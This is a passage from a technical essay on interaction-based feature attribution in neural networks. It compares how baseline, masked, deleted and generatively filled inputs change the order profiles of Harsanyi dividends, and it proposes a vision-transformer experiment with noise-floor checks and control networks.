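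Training with random masks also changes what the dividends mean, because the network comes to perform conditional removal. If the network were trained on the three copied bits, its dividends would be mostly low-order, as they are under conditional removal, rather than purely third-order, as they are for the product with a zero baseline. Training with masks therefore avoids the problem of strange inputs but introduces the problem of redundant features.

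A surrogate, such as the one that Enouen and Liu use, leaves the original network unchanged but brings in the same redundancy.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) average a fixed classifier's predictions over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. They derive how this moves Fourier coefficients from each set to its subsets. The effect on ordinary dividends is simpler, since averaging multiplies a dividend of k features by λ^k because it contributes only when all k are kept.

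With λ = 0.9, a single feature keeps 90% of its dividend and a set of ten keeps 35%. With λ = 0.5, the set of ten keeps about 0.1%. Jin and colleagues found that mild averaging reduces accuracy only slightly, so two classifiers that are almost equally accurate on complete inputs can have quite different order profiles.

### Comparisons on molecules and text

Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, compared three removal schemes on a network that predicts from a molecule's atoms and bonds whether it causes mutations. They replaced the features of absent atoms with the molecule's average, zeros or ones. The feature values describe categories, so a vector of ones stands for an atom that belongs to every category at once.

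Across 30 small molecules per baseline, the standard deviation of the masked outputs was 0.20 with the average baseline, 0.24 with zeros and 6.45 with ones. The unusual baseline of ones made the network's response about 30 times as variable, so the total strength of the dividends must have changed too. We cannot tell from these figures which orders gained the most.

On 15 even smaller molecules, they compared masking atoms with averaged features to deleting them. Their method approximates the masked outputs with a compact formula. The pairwise interactions it recovered had a similarity to the exact values of 0.99 with averaged features, but only 0.89 with deletion. They explain that deleting an atom also breaks the paths along which the network passes information, so the output changes less smoothly. If so, deletion could also produce more high-order strength, by the argument about irregular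 outputs.

Heidari and Rabusseau ran the network on every subset of atoms, which gives enough data to compute a full order profile. They used these outputs to check their approximation and did not report a profile.

With text, the choice of removal may matter much less for finding which words interact. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) examines CLIP models, which score how well a caption fits an image. It compares deleting words, hiding them from the model's attention and replacing them with a placeholder. The score for recognising interactions changed by at most 0.05 in any setting. However, the test covers only pairs, and a method can keep finding the right pairs while the size of their interaction changes.

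In their work on prompts, Qin and colleagues state that a mask token removes a word's meaning without creating off-distribution inputs. That may hold for models that learned to fill in masks, but most current language models learn to predict the next word, and "He is a [MASK] hand" is an odd sentence for them. Sridhar and colleagues replaced words in medical questions with a fixed placeholder string and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on such questions. Its missingness bias was still 0.15 and 0.17 on two question sets, compared with 0.03 or less for retrained networks on three sets of medical images.

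The unit of removal also matters. *TabSHAP* (2026) explains language models that classify table rows written out as text. It deletes whole fields because deleting a single token from "Age: 50" can leave "Age: 0", which gives a false age instead of omitting it. Two studies of the same model could find different orders solely because one removed tokens and the other removed fields.

*HarsanyiNet* (2023) uses mean values as the baseline for tabular data and zeros for handwritten digits, so a difference between its profiles for the two could come from the baseline.

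### The missing experiment

None of these studies reports full order profiles for one deep network under baseline, marginal and conditional removal, and I know of no other that does. The closest theoretical work is by Fumagalli and colleagues, who give formulas for all three on the same simple functions. The experiment is feasible, and a vision transformer would suit it well because it allows many kinds of removal without changing its weights.

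Divide each image into 12 regions, which gives 4,096 subsets. For every subset, compute the log-odds of the class that the network predicts for the complete image, under six schemes:

- black regions
- regions in the mean colour
- regions from a blurred copy
- dropped patches
- regions taken from 100 other images, the same 100 for every subset
- regions that a generative model fills in to match the visible ones, 20 times per subset

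The four schemes without averaging need one run per subset, so the total is about 508,000 runs per image. Doing everything twice for 100 images takes about 100 million runs, or 28 hours at 1,000 images a second. The generative model would be the expensive part, with some 16 million fillings. (Causal removal is missing from the list because for pixels it most naturally reduces to marginal removal.)

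The second round measures the noise floor. It should differ from the first only in details that shouldn't matter: a slightly different shade, another 100 images, new fillings, or a one-pixel shift of the whole image. With 12 features, independent noise alone has a mean order of about 7.0 and 63% of its strength at order seven or above, so a raw profile would be hard to interpret.

Measuring the dividends twice gives a better profile of their squared strength at each order. The profile adds up, at each order, the products of each dividend's two measurements. If the errors in the two rounds are independent and average to zero, the expected product is the square of the true dividend, without the noise that squaring a single measurement would add. Errors that both rounds share would remain.

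The dividends should be computed from the raw outputs, without removing a learned noise term as Zhang and colleagues do in their work on fine-tuning, because that correction tends to lower the high-order share. The same outputs also give the absolute and signed profiles, the Fourier coefficients and the average score for each number of visible regions, without running the network again.

Two more networks would serve as controls. The first scores each region separately and adds up the scores, so it has no interactions between regions. If it shows any strength above order 1 under the first five schemes, the experiment has an error. Under generative filling, such strength would come from redundancy in the images or errors in the fillings. The second is an untrained copy of the transformer, which would show how much of the profile comes from the architecture and the masks alone.

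If the trained network's high-order strength appears in both rounds with black, mean-coloured, dropped and borrowed regions, no single filling can be responsible for it. If it appears only with black regions, it reflects how the network responds to black regions. If it appears only with generative filling, the additive control should show something similar.

A version for text could compare replacing words with a mask token, deleting them, swapping in words from other sentences, and swapping in words that a language model fills in. For tables, a first result may need no new model runs. The *shapiq* package from Muschalik and colleagues includes stored model outputs, and if these cover both marginal and conditional removal for the same model and instance, the two profiles can be computed from them using only addition and subtraction.
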